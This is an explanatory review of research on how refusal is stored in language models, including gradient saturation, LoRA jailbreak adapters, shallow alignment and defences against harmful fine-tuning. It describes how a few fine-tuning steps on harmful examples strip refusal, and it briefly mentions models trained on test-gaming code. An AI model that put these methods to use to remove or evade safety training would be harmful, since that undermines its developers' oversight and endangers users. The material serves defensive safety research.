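# What vanishing gradients on harmful data reveal about how refusal is stored in language models

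## Refusal training, gradients and the question of where refusal is stored

Refusal means that a language model declines a request its developers consider harmful, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Models first learn from a very large body of text, including dangerous material, and developers add refusal afterwards as part of safety alignment. *DataShield* (2026), a paper on risky training data, notes that the result may stay fragile, since later training or unfamiliar kinds of input can weaken it.

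This fragility leaves it unclear what refusal training does to a model. It might leave the dangerous knowledge intact and add a small mechanism that blocks its use, or it might change the model more thoroughly. Gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes a model, offer one clue. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data produce strong gradients towards losing safety in a model that refuses, but very weak gradients in a model that already complies. It is easy to read too much into this contrast without some background on how training works.

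### From base model to aligned model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The model draws the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

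Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains the model to predict the next token across a vast collection of documents and produces a base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls this objective misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and its training method became the template for turning a base model into an aligned one.

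The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write example responses, and training makes each token of those responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label data and used about 13,000 training prompts at this step. To teach refusal, developers mix harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the objective as a weighted sum of the losses on these two sets, where putting more weight on the refusals makes the model safer but may make it less useful. Without the ordinary requests, a model can learn to refuse everything, as happened when Ham and colleagues trained an add-on module on refusals alone.

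Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to score the preferred ones higher. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. A penalty, usually based on the KL divergence, keeps it from drifting too far from the model it was before RLHF. For two probability distributions P and Q over next tokens, the KL divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of P × ln(P/Q).

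Suppose an aligned model starts its reply with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the base model's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. The divergence of the base model from the aligned model is about 1.36. If the two distributions were identical, the divergence would be zero in both directions.

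Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of one and lowering the other relative to a reference copy of itself. Each pair has a weight that depends on how well the model already ranks it. The weight starts at 0.5, when the model and its reference copy are identical, and falls to about 0.007 once the preferred response leads by 5 on the method's implicit reward scale. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

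The mathematics behind DPO also bears on how refusal is stored. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the RLHF objective, in which the ideal model's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Two harmful answers with the same low reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. Both become rare, but neither's probability reaches zero. In theory, then, this kind of training suppresses harmful answers without otherwise changing them. But the formula describes output probabilities at a perfect optimum, and real training stops short of that and changes weights that many behaviours share.

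### Harmful fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. AI companies sell it as a service so that customers can adapt a model to their own data. In harmful fine-tuning, those data contain harmful requests paired with answers that comply. If the training succeeds, the model is jailbroken, meaning it answers requests it used to refuse.

Refusal can also disappear without any harmful data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes safety-trained models that complied with none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning. After training on 100 randomly chosen benign examples, one of them complied with 83 percent. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced that figure, but only to 54.2 percent. So a gradient that points directly against refusal makes the damage worse, but ordinary drift causes a lot of damage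 even without one.

Much of this work uses LoRA adapters, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced as a way to fine-tune with less compute and memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536. Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly.

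Being able to remove an adapter is useful for studying refusal. If a model complies with the adapter attached and refuses again once it is removed, the original weights still contain everything refusal needs. The adapter's small size doesn't show that refusal is thin, because small adapters can produce many kinds of change. Hu and colleagues found that rank one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to ordinary tasks, in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Size would count as evidence only if undoing refusal took an unusually small adapter.

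### Loss and gradient on a single token

Language models are trained using the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the training example. The loss on a response is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

The gradient gives, for each weight in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* that if the model's prediction already agrees with the training example, the gradient is small, so the weights hardly move and the model learns almost nothing from the example.

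The size of the effect can be calculated from the logits. If z is the correct token's logit, the loss is −z plus the logarithm of the sum of *e* raised to each logit in the vocabulary. As z increases, the first term falls at a rate of 1 and the second rises at a rate of p, the model's probability for the correct token, so the gradient on z is p − 1. The gradient on every other token's logit is that token's probability. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives the same result for the whole vocabulary at once.

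Suppose the compliant answer in a harmful training example starts with the token "Sure". An aligned model might give that token a probability of 0.001, so the loss is 6.9 and the gradient on the token's logit has size 0.999. After enough harmful fine-tuning, the probability might be 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.105 and the size of the gradient to 0.1. This is called saturation. The model already fits the example, so further training on it has little effect.

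Real models behave much like this. *GradShield* (2026) tracked the most likely first word of the response in three models during harmful fine-tuning. At the start, it was mostly "I", which opens a refusal, but it shifted during training. The gap between the logits of "I" and "Sure" began to shrink as the rate of harmful answers began to rise. The formula for the other tokens explains why both logits move. If "I" has probability 0.95, the gradient on its logit is 0.95, so nearly all the downward pressure is on the refusal token's logit.

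The gradient does not change in proportion to the loss, however. Between the two cases, the loss fell by a factor of about 66 and the gradient by a factor of 10. When compliance is very unlikely, the gradient hardly changes. A compliant opening with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 and a gradient of almost exactly 1, practically the same as at a probability of 0.001. A large gradient on the logits therefore shows that the model is unlikely to comply, but gives almost no information about how firmly it refuses.

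### Two meanings of "vanishing gradient"

Papers on refusal describe gradients that vanish in two quite different situations. (Neither is the older problem in which gradients shrink on their way back through a network's many layers.)

In the first situation, shown in the worked example, the gradient vanishes because of the model's current state. The model already gives harmful answers, so training on them produces only a tiny gradient. Zhou and colleagues used this idea in a 2023 defence. They added parameters that made the model comply with harmful requests during fine-tuning, so that harmful examples would produce little gradient, and switched those parameters off afterwards.

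The second situation arises during safety training, when the model is learning to refuse. The opening tokens of the response receive a strong gradient and the later ones very little. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to the same p − 1. Once a response has begun with "I cannot", even a base model finds the rest of a refusal fairly predictable, so the later tokens contribute little gradient. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for training that penalises harm, but for a different reason. Past the point where the response's harmfulness is settled, which Young calls the harm horizon, the choice of token no longer affects the penalty, so the harm term gives no gradient even where the model is very unsure which token comes next. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment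 Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute the fading to the influence of early tokens on all later predictions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the outcome its usual name, shallow alignment.

Confusing the two leads to bad inferences. A jailbroken model's tiny gradient on harmful answers comes from a model that has stopped refusing, so it cannot show which tokens the original safety training changed. Likewise, an aligned model can have weak gradients late in a refusal and still have very large gradients on harmful data later.

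A model can have small gradients on harmful data and still refuse harmful requests. *Antibody* (2026) presents a defence that trains a model to refuse while flattening the loss around its weights. Before any fine-tuning, harmful examples produced clearly smaller gradients in this model than in a conventionally trained one. The gradient on the weights is the product of the error on the logits and how much the logits respond when the weights move. Compliance makes the gradient small by reducing the error, but flattening reduces the logits' response instead, so the model can keep refusing.

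### What "stored" can mean

Refusal need not be stored in one particular place in a neural network, because each weight is shared by many behaviours and any one response depends on a great many weights. It is more useful to define how refusal is stored in terms of interventions, by asking what has to change, and by how much, before refusal disappears, and what has to change before it comes back.

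The answer depends on the unit, which might be training steps, distance in weight space, the number of internal components to disable, or the shift in output probabilities. In the example above, taking "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.9 means raising its logit by about 9.1 relative to the rest of the vocabulary. That figure describes the change in output precisely, but it doesn't show whether one component or ten thousand must change to produce it. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) observe a similar split among existing explanations of fragile alignment, where some concern the geometry of gradients and others the shift in a model's outputs.

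Two models can perform alike on a refusal test and still differ in how easily further training changes their refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested this by taking one partly trained model and continuing its pretraining on 500 million tokens, using web text in one branch and safety text in the other. Both branches then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and identical DPO. Erosion was measured as the refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning minus the rate after DPO. The safety branch showed less erosion, even though it did not consistently refuse more before DPO.

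### Three accounts and their predictions

According to the gate account, refusal training adds a small switch and leaves the underlying capability intact. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that the capability to generate harmful content survives safety training, which only makes the model less likely to use it. Its argument relies on studies of reasoning, in which reinforcement learning seemed to change how often a model used its existing abilities without giving it new ones. The analogy to safety training is reasonable but needs its own evidence.

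According to the partial-removal account, training to refuse also destroys some of the capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that their aligned models got worse at reading comprehension and translation, which they called an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that this happens because safety updates can disturb directions in the weights that general abilities also use. These findings show that alignment can weaken a model's general abilities, but they don't show that it removes dangerous knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues also greatly reduced the tax by mixing pretraining text back into training.

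The third possibility is that capability survives while refusal is spread across many parts of the model. By contrast, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) places alignment in a small, sensitive subspace of the weights. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) cite earlier work that traced safety behaviour to 50 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens), 5 percent of a model's neurons, or even a single neuron. In their own experiments, however, refusal was fairly evenly spread in one model family after some kinds of training, so the answer may differ between models.

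The accounts make different predictions about five measurements:

| Measurement | Gate over intact capability | Partial removal of capability | Refusal spread through many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on harmful answers | Large while the model refuses, close to zero as soon as it complies | Still sizeable after the model complies, on tokens that need the lost knowledge | Large across many layers, shrinking gradually |
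| Steps to undo refusal | Few | Few for compliance, many for competent answers | More, with partial refusals along the way |
| Token position | The first few tokens | Wherever an answer needs the lost knowledge | Early and late tokens alike |
| Internal location | A few directions, heads or neurons | Includes weights that hold the knowledge | Many components that can stand in for one another |
| Relearning speed | Very fast, since only the switch has to move | Slower, nearer to that of a model that never had the knowledge | Fast for the knowledge, once refusal has given way |

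These are tendencies, and some are weaker than they look. Undoing refusal in a few training steps would fit the gate account, but each step changes every trainable weight at once, so even a widely spread mechanism might be undone quickly. The accounts can also be true together, because whether knowledge survived is a separate question from whether refusal is compact. A model could have both a compact refusal switch and some damaged knowledge.

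The gradient contrast alone is even weaker evidence. The gradient shrinks when any model is trained on harmful answers until it fits them, whether training switched off a gate, dismantled a widely distributed mechanism or retaught lost knowledge. Distinguishing these accounts would require examining how the model reaches that point and, above all, comparing it with a model that never had the knowledge. If the refusing model learns to give competent harmful answers no faster than the comparison model, the result would count against the gate account.

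## Gradients on harmful data in aligned and jailbroken models

### A removable module that leaves little to learn

The small gradients of jailbroken models first attracted interest as a defence for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. Zhou and colleagues used a removable LoRA adapter, which they called a security vector, to make a model comply with harmful requests only while it trained, so that it had little to learn from harmful examples.

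Zhou and colleagues first froze the model and trained the adapter on harmful answers until the model complied with the adapter attached. They then fine-tuned only the model's own weights on the customer's data, with the adapter still contributing to every prediction. Because the model and adapter together already predicted the harmful answers, harmful examples left little error to learn from, while ordinary examples still produced errors that changed the weights. The adapter might stop working partway through fine-tuning if it were fitted only to the original weights, so they prepared it while also moving the model's weights towards the harmful answers, updating the adapter several times for each step the weights took.

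In the main experiment, the adapter learned from 100 harmful examples, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, then trained on 1,000 different ones. GPT-3.5 rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 was the worst. Without the adapter, 55 percent of answers got a 5, averaged over three test sets. With the adapter attached during training and removed before testing, no answers got a 5, and the average rating was 1.06, compared with 1.02 before any fine-tuning. The protected model could still learn other material, and it perfectly memorised 100 invented biographies mixed into the same data. When another dataset trained it to take on a new name and obey every instruction, it took the name but still refused harmful requests.

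Training on the 1,000 harmful examples still lowered accuracy on school maths problems, from 22.2 to 20.5 percent in the protected model and to 19.6 percent in the unprotected one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models either learned something unintended from the data or were trained for too many steps. Protection also weakened when they fine-tuned with larger steps than they had used to prepare the adapter, and it recovered when they prepared a new adapter with the larger steps. One would expect this if the errors on harmful data are small only in a limited region of weight space.

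All of this is indirect evidence about gradients. Zhou and colleagues argued that small errors mean small gradients, but they measured only behaviour.

### Measuring the push against safety

Ham and colleagues measured gradients in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an aligned model, and in a copy they had jailbroken with a LoRA adapter. For harmful data they used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, and for harmless data they used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

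They first mapped the loss around each model by moving its weights along two random directions and computing the loss at every point. On harmful data, the aligned model was partway up a slope, with a lot of room to descend, while the jailbroken model was already close to the bottom. On the maths problems, both models still had room to descend. The jailbreaking adapter had trained on a different collection of harmful answers, so the low loss on BeaverTails didn't come from memorising its examples.

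Two random directions are a tiny sample of a space with billions of dimensions, and a map of the loss doesn't show whether the slope leads away from safety. Ham and colleagues therefore defined a Safety Gradient Score for each layer:

S = the average, over all examples, of (g · v) / ‖v‖

Here g is the gradient from one training example, and v is a "safety direction" of length ‖v‖, taken from the weights of an adapter trained to make the model safer. The dot product g · v multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing it by ‖v‖ gives the signed length of the part of g that lies along v. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to ‖v‖ to avoid dividing by zero. A negative score means training on the example makes the model less safe. This interpretation requires g to point in the direction training moves the weights, which is the opposite of the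 gradient as defined earlier.

Suppose a layer had only two weights and the safety direction were (3, 4), which has length 5. An example that pushed the weights by (−4, −2) would score (−12 − 8)/5, or −4. A push one hundredth of that size in the same direction would score −0.04. A push of (4, −3) is as long as the safety direction but would score zero because it is perpendicular to it.

Ham and colleagues averaged the score over 1,000 examples from each dataset, in layers 0 to 15. Harmful and harmless data both scored negative in the aligned model and close to zero in the jailbroken model. The result for harmless data fits the finding that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

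To check that the jailbroken model could still learn useful things, they measured the length of its gradients on the maths problems, this time in layers 15 and above. The gradients were about as long as the aligned model's. Projecting them onto the aligned model's gradients hardly shortened them, so they also pointed in much the same direction.

The two near-zero scores probably have different causes. On harmful data, the loss map shows that the jailbroken model has few errors left to correct, so a small gradient is the natural explanation. On maths, the model still has plenty to learn. Its gradient seems to have lost the part that pointed against safety and kept the rest, like the perpendicular push in the example. It isn't clear why, since an aligned model doesn't refuse maths problems anyway. Ham and colleagues measured the score and the length in different parts of the network, so the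 maths gradients may also have shrunk in the early layers. The score is also an average of positive and negative numbers, so examples that push in opposite directions can cancel out.

Ham and colleagues used layers 0 to 15 because the contrast between the models was clearest there, so the contrast over the whole network is presumably weaker. They note that the cutoff at layer 15 is specific to this model. The safety direction also comes from a single adapter trained on one dataset, and another way of making the model safer might have given a different direction.

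### Blocking the gradient as a test

Measurements taken before training can't show that the gradient affects what the model learns. The defence that Ham and colleagues built on those measurements comes closer to testing this. If harmful data weaken refusal through the gradients that jailbreaking removes, then a model jailbroken only during training should still refuse harmful requests afterwards.

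They used 1,000 training examples, 10 percent of them harmful and the rest maths problems. They kept a frozen jailbreaking adapter attached while training a second adapter on this data, then removed the jailbreaking adapter before testing. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged harmful.

The full method adds one more adapter, which they trained to bring refusals back while the model was jailbroken. After fine-tuning, they averaged this adapter with the one that had learned the customer's task. They first reduced the overlap between the two so that the added refusals wouldn't disturb the new skill.

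| Training | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.2 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| With the temporary jailbreaking adapter | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| With the refusal adapter alone | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| Full method | 8.4 | 77.5 |

The full method gives the best results, but the refusal adapter achieves nearly the same harmful score without temporary jailbreaking. The 18.0 for the temporary adapter alone tests the gradient claim. In that setup, the model refused about as often after fine-tuning as before, even though a tenth of its training data taught it to comply.

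The temporary adapter also helped when the data contained no harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths raised the harmful score to 32.6, while the adapter kept it at 17.8. Maths accuracy was also higher with the adapter, at 75.1 percent compared with 71.3 percent. So the push against safety that Ham and colleagues measured on harmless data did make the model more harmful, and removing it seems to have helped the model learn maths. They think the adapter suppresses the updates that damage safety and leaves the useful ones alone. Too little training data can't explain the accuracy gap, because ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 maths problems still reached only 71.6 percent.

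Their rerun of the original security vectors gives an even cleaner result. With ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score rose from 33.0 to 81.0 as the harmful share of the data went from zero to 100 percent. With a security vector attached, it stayed between 22.1 and 25.3 throughout. Saturation predicts this, because a model that already fits harmful answers should not be affected by how many more of them it sees.

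Saturation also predicts that a weak jailbreak should protect less. Ham and colleagues trained a version of the temporary adapter on only 100 examples, and it barely jailbroke the model, which had a harmful score of 23.8 with the adapter attached. An adapter trained on 500 examples raised the score to 84.1. After fine-tuning with the full method, the harmful scores were 20.8 with the weak adapter and 11.0 with the strong one. They also cut the refusal adapter's training data by the same amount, so the weak jailbreak may not account for the whole difference. But the weaker refusal adapter still had a harmful score of only 9.6 when tested by itself, which suggests that most of the difference came from the weak jailbreak.

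Ham and colleagues' results for two defences that leave the model aligned during training fit less well. Both defences had negative Safety Gradient Scores on harmful and harmless data, much like ordinary fine-tuning. Yet the resulting models had harmful scores of 21.5 and 26.0, far below 75.2 and not much worse than the temporary adapter's 18.0. A negative Safety Gradient Score at the start of training evidently doesn't determine how harmful the model becomes.

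The full method worked on six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, including two versions of LLaMA3-8B with strengthened refusals, and produced harmful scores between 3.0 and 8.4. Today's leading systems are much larger. Ham and colleagues also point out that the defence depends on jailbreaking the model. If future models resist jailbreaking, harmful data will keep producing gradients and the temporary adapter will protect less.

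### Other ways of supplying a trait during training

The same reasoning should apply to traits other than refusal. In October 2025, two groups showed that asking a model for an unwanted trait during training can keep it from acquiring the trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. But when they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

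Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. To test this, they taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model it was Bob then worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish, but telling it that it was Alice worked less well than asking for capitals. How predictable the prompt makes the behaviour clearly matters, though the effect isn't reliable.

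Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a formula for the effect:

change in the trait = k × (T* − T₀)

T* is how strongly the training data reward the trait, T₀ is how strongly the model already shows it when given the prompt, and k is how much of the change remains without the prompt. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 on a trait, the data reward a score of 80, and k is 1. Ordinary training adds 70 points. If a prompt already raises the score to 60, training adds only 20, so the model scores 30 without the prompt. If the prompt raises it to 80, training adds nothing. This is the same idea as saturation, described in terms of behaviour instead of gradients.

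The formula predicts that prompts that bring out more of the trait should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The fifth case was a base model trained on code that cheats by passing only the visible tests. None of the prompts made this model cheat before training, yet some still protected it, so saturation can't be the whole explanation. In preliminary experiments, protection also seemed to fade with longer training in some settings. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training gradually overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt.

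A model that rarely shows a trait at test time may still have learned it. Tan and colleagues could bring back suppressed traits fairly easily with other system prompts, including some that didn't ask for the trait. The same worry applies to defences against harmful fine-tuning. Ham and colleagues tested their full method with several jailbreak attacks, which produced harmful scores between 3.1 and 27.0, compared with 53.0 to 74.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't report the same test for the temporary adapter alone.

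Another weakness of prompts is that they don't work if the model refuses to do what they ask. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to keep an aligned model from learning hate speech. The model refused to write hate speech even when prompted to, so the prompt offered no protection. A frozen adapter trained on hate speech did protect the model. It works much like a security vector, and in most of their experiments it lowered the loss at the start of training, as saturation would predict. A random adapter of the same size offered no protection, and an adapter carrying an unrelated trait gave some, but much less than one carrying the right trait. With the plain version of the method, the researchers also found no new prompts that brought the suppressed trait back, but they found many after using inoculation prompts.

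A third approach, preventative steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training and is removed afterwards. This approach appears to work the same way as the first two. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" persona.

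They measured the cosine between the direction in which training pushes the model's activations and the direction associated with the persona. A positive value means training strengthens the persona. The values are small because the persona is only one direction among thousands.

| Added during training | Cosine at the start | Loss at the start | "Evil" score afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
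| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.703 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 | 31.6 |
| Steering vector | −0.0214 | 3.968 | 33.3 |

The two defences protected about equally well at these strengths, but in different ways. The prompts lowered the loss and brought the push towards the persona close to zero, which looks like saturation. The steering vector raised the loss and reversed the push.

The reversal follows from how the loss changes as more of the vector is added. The rate of change equals the sum, over all token positions, of the loss gradient's dot product with the vector. At first the loss falls because the vector supplies some of the "evil" in the data. The loss is lowest when the vector supplies about as much as the data contain, and at that point the push along the vector is zero. Beyond it, the vector supplies too much and training pushes in the opposite direction. Grant and colleagues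 found the minimum at a strength of 0.75, and they used a strength of 2. At still higher strengths, the loss kept rising and the protection kept improving.

This difference also appears in models that already have the trait. When Grant and colleagues trained an already "evil" model on more of the same data, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with undefended training. A set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point, although single prompts did somewhat better in other tests. Training can remove a trait by pushing against it, but it leaves a model unchanged if the model has nothing more to learn from the data.

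Grant and colleagues then changed the gradient directly. Forcing it to point away from the persona during training on "evil" data reduced the final score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the persona during training on normal data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, but made the answers much less coherent. So the gradient's direction can cause or prevent the trait. But removing the gradient's component along the persona direction left the score at 89.6, almost the same as in undefended training. Removing it did not change how well inoculation prompts protected the model, but it made steering less effective, raising the final score from 23.6 to 43.2.

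These experiments are a reason to interpret the Safety Gradient Score cautiously, because it also measures a single direction. In the "evil" experiments, a value of zero along one direction did not protect the model by itself. If the same is true of refusal, the near-zero score is largely a side effect, and the temporary adapter works because it reduces the model's errors on harmful data as a whole. That would also explain how two defences with negative scores could protect nearly as well. The comparison isn't exact, since Grant and colleagues studied a personality trait using activations, while Ham and colleagues studied refusal using weights.

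### What a small gradient can show about storage

Gradients shrink on any data that a model has learned to fit, so a jailbroken model's small gradients on harmful data don't by themselves show that the harmful capability existed before the jailbreak.

Riché and colleagues illustrate this with a skill that was new to the model, a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct couldn't write in this cipher. They trained an adapter on about 48,000 examples of it, froze the adapter, and then trained the model on 50,000 French answers written in the cipher. After they removed the adapter, the model could answer in French but hadn't reliably learned the cipher. The adapter had reduced the pressure on the model to learn a skill it never had before. A jailbreaking adapter that taught a model dangerous knowledge from scratch could therefore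 produce the same small gradients and the same protection as one that only switched off refusal.

Grant and colleagues observed a similar change during training. In the run with no defence, the push towards the "evil" persona disappeared as the model acquired the persona, with the cosine falling from 0.0122 to −0.0041. The model before and after training differed in the same way as the aligned and jailbroken models.

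Other results from the same experiments are better evidence for the gate account, especially how little data it takes to jailbreak a model. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, ten harmful examples were enough for 23 percent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to get the worst rating, on requests that weren't in the training data. Ten examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer such a variety of requests. The cipher, by contrast, really was new to the model. Without the protective adapter, the quality of the decoded French was close to zero after 5,000 examples and only a little above 0.2 after 50,000. The difference in the amount of data needed is very large, though the models and tasks are different and a cipher may be unusually hard to learn.

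The number of examples is still a crude measure. With 100 examples, Zhou and colleagues trained an adapter that fully defended one model, while Ham and colleagues, with the same number, barely managed to jailbreak another. The two groups trained their adapters differently, and the length and intensity of training can matter as much as the amount of data.

The jailbreaking adapter used by Ham and colleagues was trained on one collection of harmful answers, but the model with the adapter also had low loss on answers from another. If the adapter had supplied the content itself, it should have helped mainly with topics in its training data. More likely, the adapter trained the model to comply, and the content came from pretraining.

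Refusal also returns when the adapter is removed, which by itself shows only that the original weights still contain it. The harmful score of 18.0 also shows that refusal survived training on other data while the adapter overrode it, as the gate account predicts. These results don't show that the gate is small, because an adapter that touches many layers could also override a mechanism spread across many layers.

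It is also still possible that safety training removed some dangerous knowledge. The classifier that produces the harmful score judges whether an answer is harmful, and an answer can be harmful in intent but useless in practice. A jailbroken model that had lost important technical details could therefore still get a very high harmful score. Its gradients might reveal the missing knowledge, but only on the few tokens where those details belong. The Safety Gradient Score could easily miss them because it combines all the tokens of a response and measures only the part of the gradient that lies along the safety direction.

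## How few fine-tuning steps undo refusal

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, training on ten harmful examples noticeably weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, but the number of examples doesn't show how long the model trained on them. The number of gradient steps measures this more directly, because each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples and updates the weights once.

### Six gradient steps

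Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. During fine-tuning, they tested it on a separate set of 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The aligned model initially gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of them. This rose to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four, and 87.9 percent after six.

To see where in the response the change happened, they took three measurements at each token position. The first was the loss on the training answers, which in the aligned model was far higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. The second was the length of the gradient, which followed the same pattern. This is what the p − 1 formula predicts, because the aligned model gives a compliant opening almost no probability, but once the opening is in place, the rest of the answer is much easier to predict.

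The third measurement was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned model, computed on the fine-tuned model's own answers to the test requests. It shows how far the change carried over to new requests. The divergence grew within a few steps, much more at the first few positions than at later ones.

Large gradients on the first tokens probably cause fast divergence because harmful answers tend to open in similar ways, even though their content differs a lot. The gradients from those tokens should therefore add up across a batch, while those from later tokens partly cancel. The opening also affects everything after it, so a model that no longer starts with "I cannot" can write a full harmful answer without much change to its later predictions.

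The softmax function alone would produce something like the jump from 22.4 to 76.4 percent, so the jump need not indicate a threshold. Even when logits move steadily, probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in between. Converting the compliance rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes this effect. The log-odds rose by 2.9 in the first two steps, 2.4 in the next two and 0.8 in the last two. So the push towards compliance was strongest at the start and weakened as the model came to fit the answers, as saturation predicts. This is only a rough check, since a rate over 330 requests isn't the probability of a single token.

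The KL curve shows where the predictions moved, but not that this movement caused the compliance. One of the remedies Qi and colleagues tested is better evidence of a causal link, because it kept compliance low by holding the predictions for the first few tokens close to the aligned model's.

### Models that never learned to refuse

The same harmful data might also quickly affect a model that didn't refuse in the first place. In *Vaccine*, an early paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) started with two copies of the base model Llama-2-7B and trained only one to give safe answers to harmful requests. They then trained both copies on 1,000 examples, mostly from a task of labelling the sentiment of film reviews, with a varying share of harmful examples mixed in. They used a classifier to measure what percentage of each copy's answers to new harmful requests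 were harmful.

| Harmful share of the data | Never aligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 48.6 |
| 1% | 65.6 | 49.8 |
| 5% | 81.0 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 55.2 |
| 20% | 79.2 | 60.0 |

Whenever the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples, the aligned model gave far fewer harmful answers than the never-aligned one, so those examples didn't cancel its safety training. But that training seems to have been weak to begin with, since nearly half of the aligned model's answers were harmful even after fine-tuning on clean data. The never-aligned model was safer after clean fine-tuning, a result Huang and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

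They also tracked two quantities on the original safety examples. Alignment loss is the model's loss on the safe answers, and embedding drift is the distance between the attention layers' outputs before and after fine-tuning. In the aligned model, both were higher when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. In the never-aligned model, alignment loss started high and stayed about level because the model had never learned the safe answers, and its embeddings drifted less.

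In a run with 10 percent harmful data, the aligned model's embedding drift began to rise at around step 1,000 and its alignment loss at around step 1,500. Huang and colleagues conclude that drift breaks the alignment. The timing is consistent with this, but drift and loss could rise together without one causing the other, and an embedding can move a long way and still carry the same information.

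The alignment loss also stayed surprisingly small. In a nearly standard version of the aligned model, it rose from 0.004 to 0.044, although 54.4 percent of the model's answers were harmful by the end. If this loss is an average per token, as is usual, the model still typically gave each token of the safe answers a probability of about 96 percent. But the total loss over a 100-token answer would be 4.4. If all of it fell on the first token, that token's probability would be about 1 percent, so the model could have almost stopped opening with a refusal even though the average loss was small.

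### Alignment data and durability

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) built their own aligned models to vary the safety data. They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary chat examples mixed with up to about 7,700 safety examples. They then trained the resulting models on harmful or ordinary data and used a classifier to score the models' answers to harmful requests.

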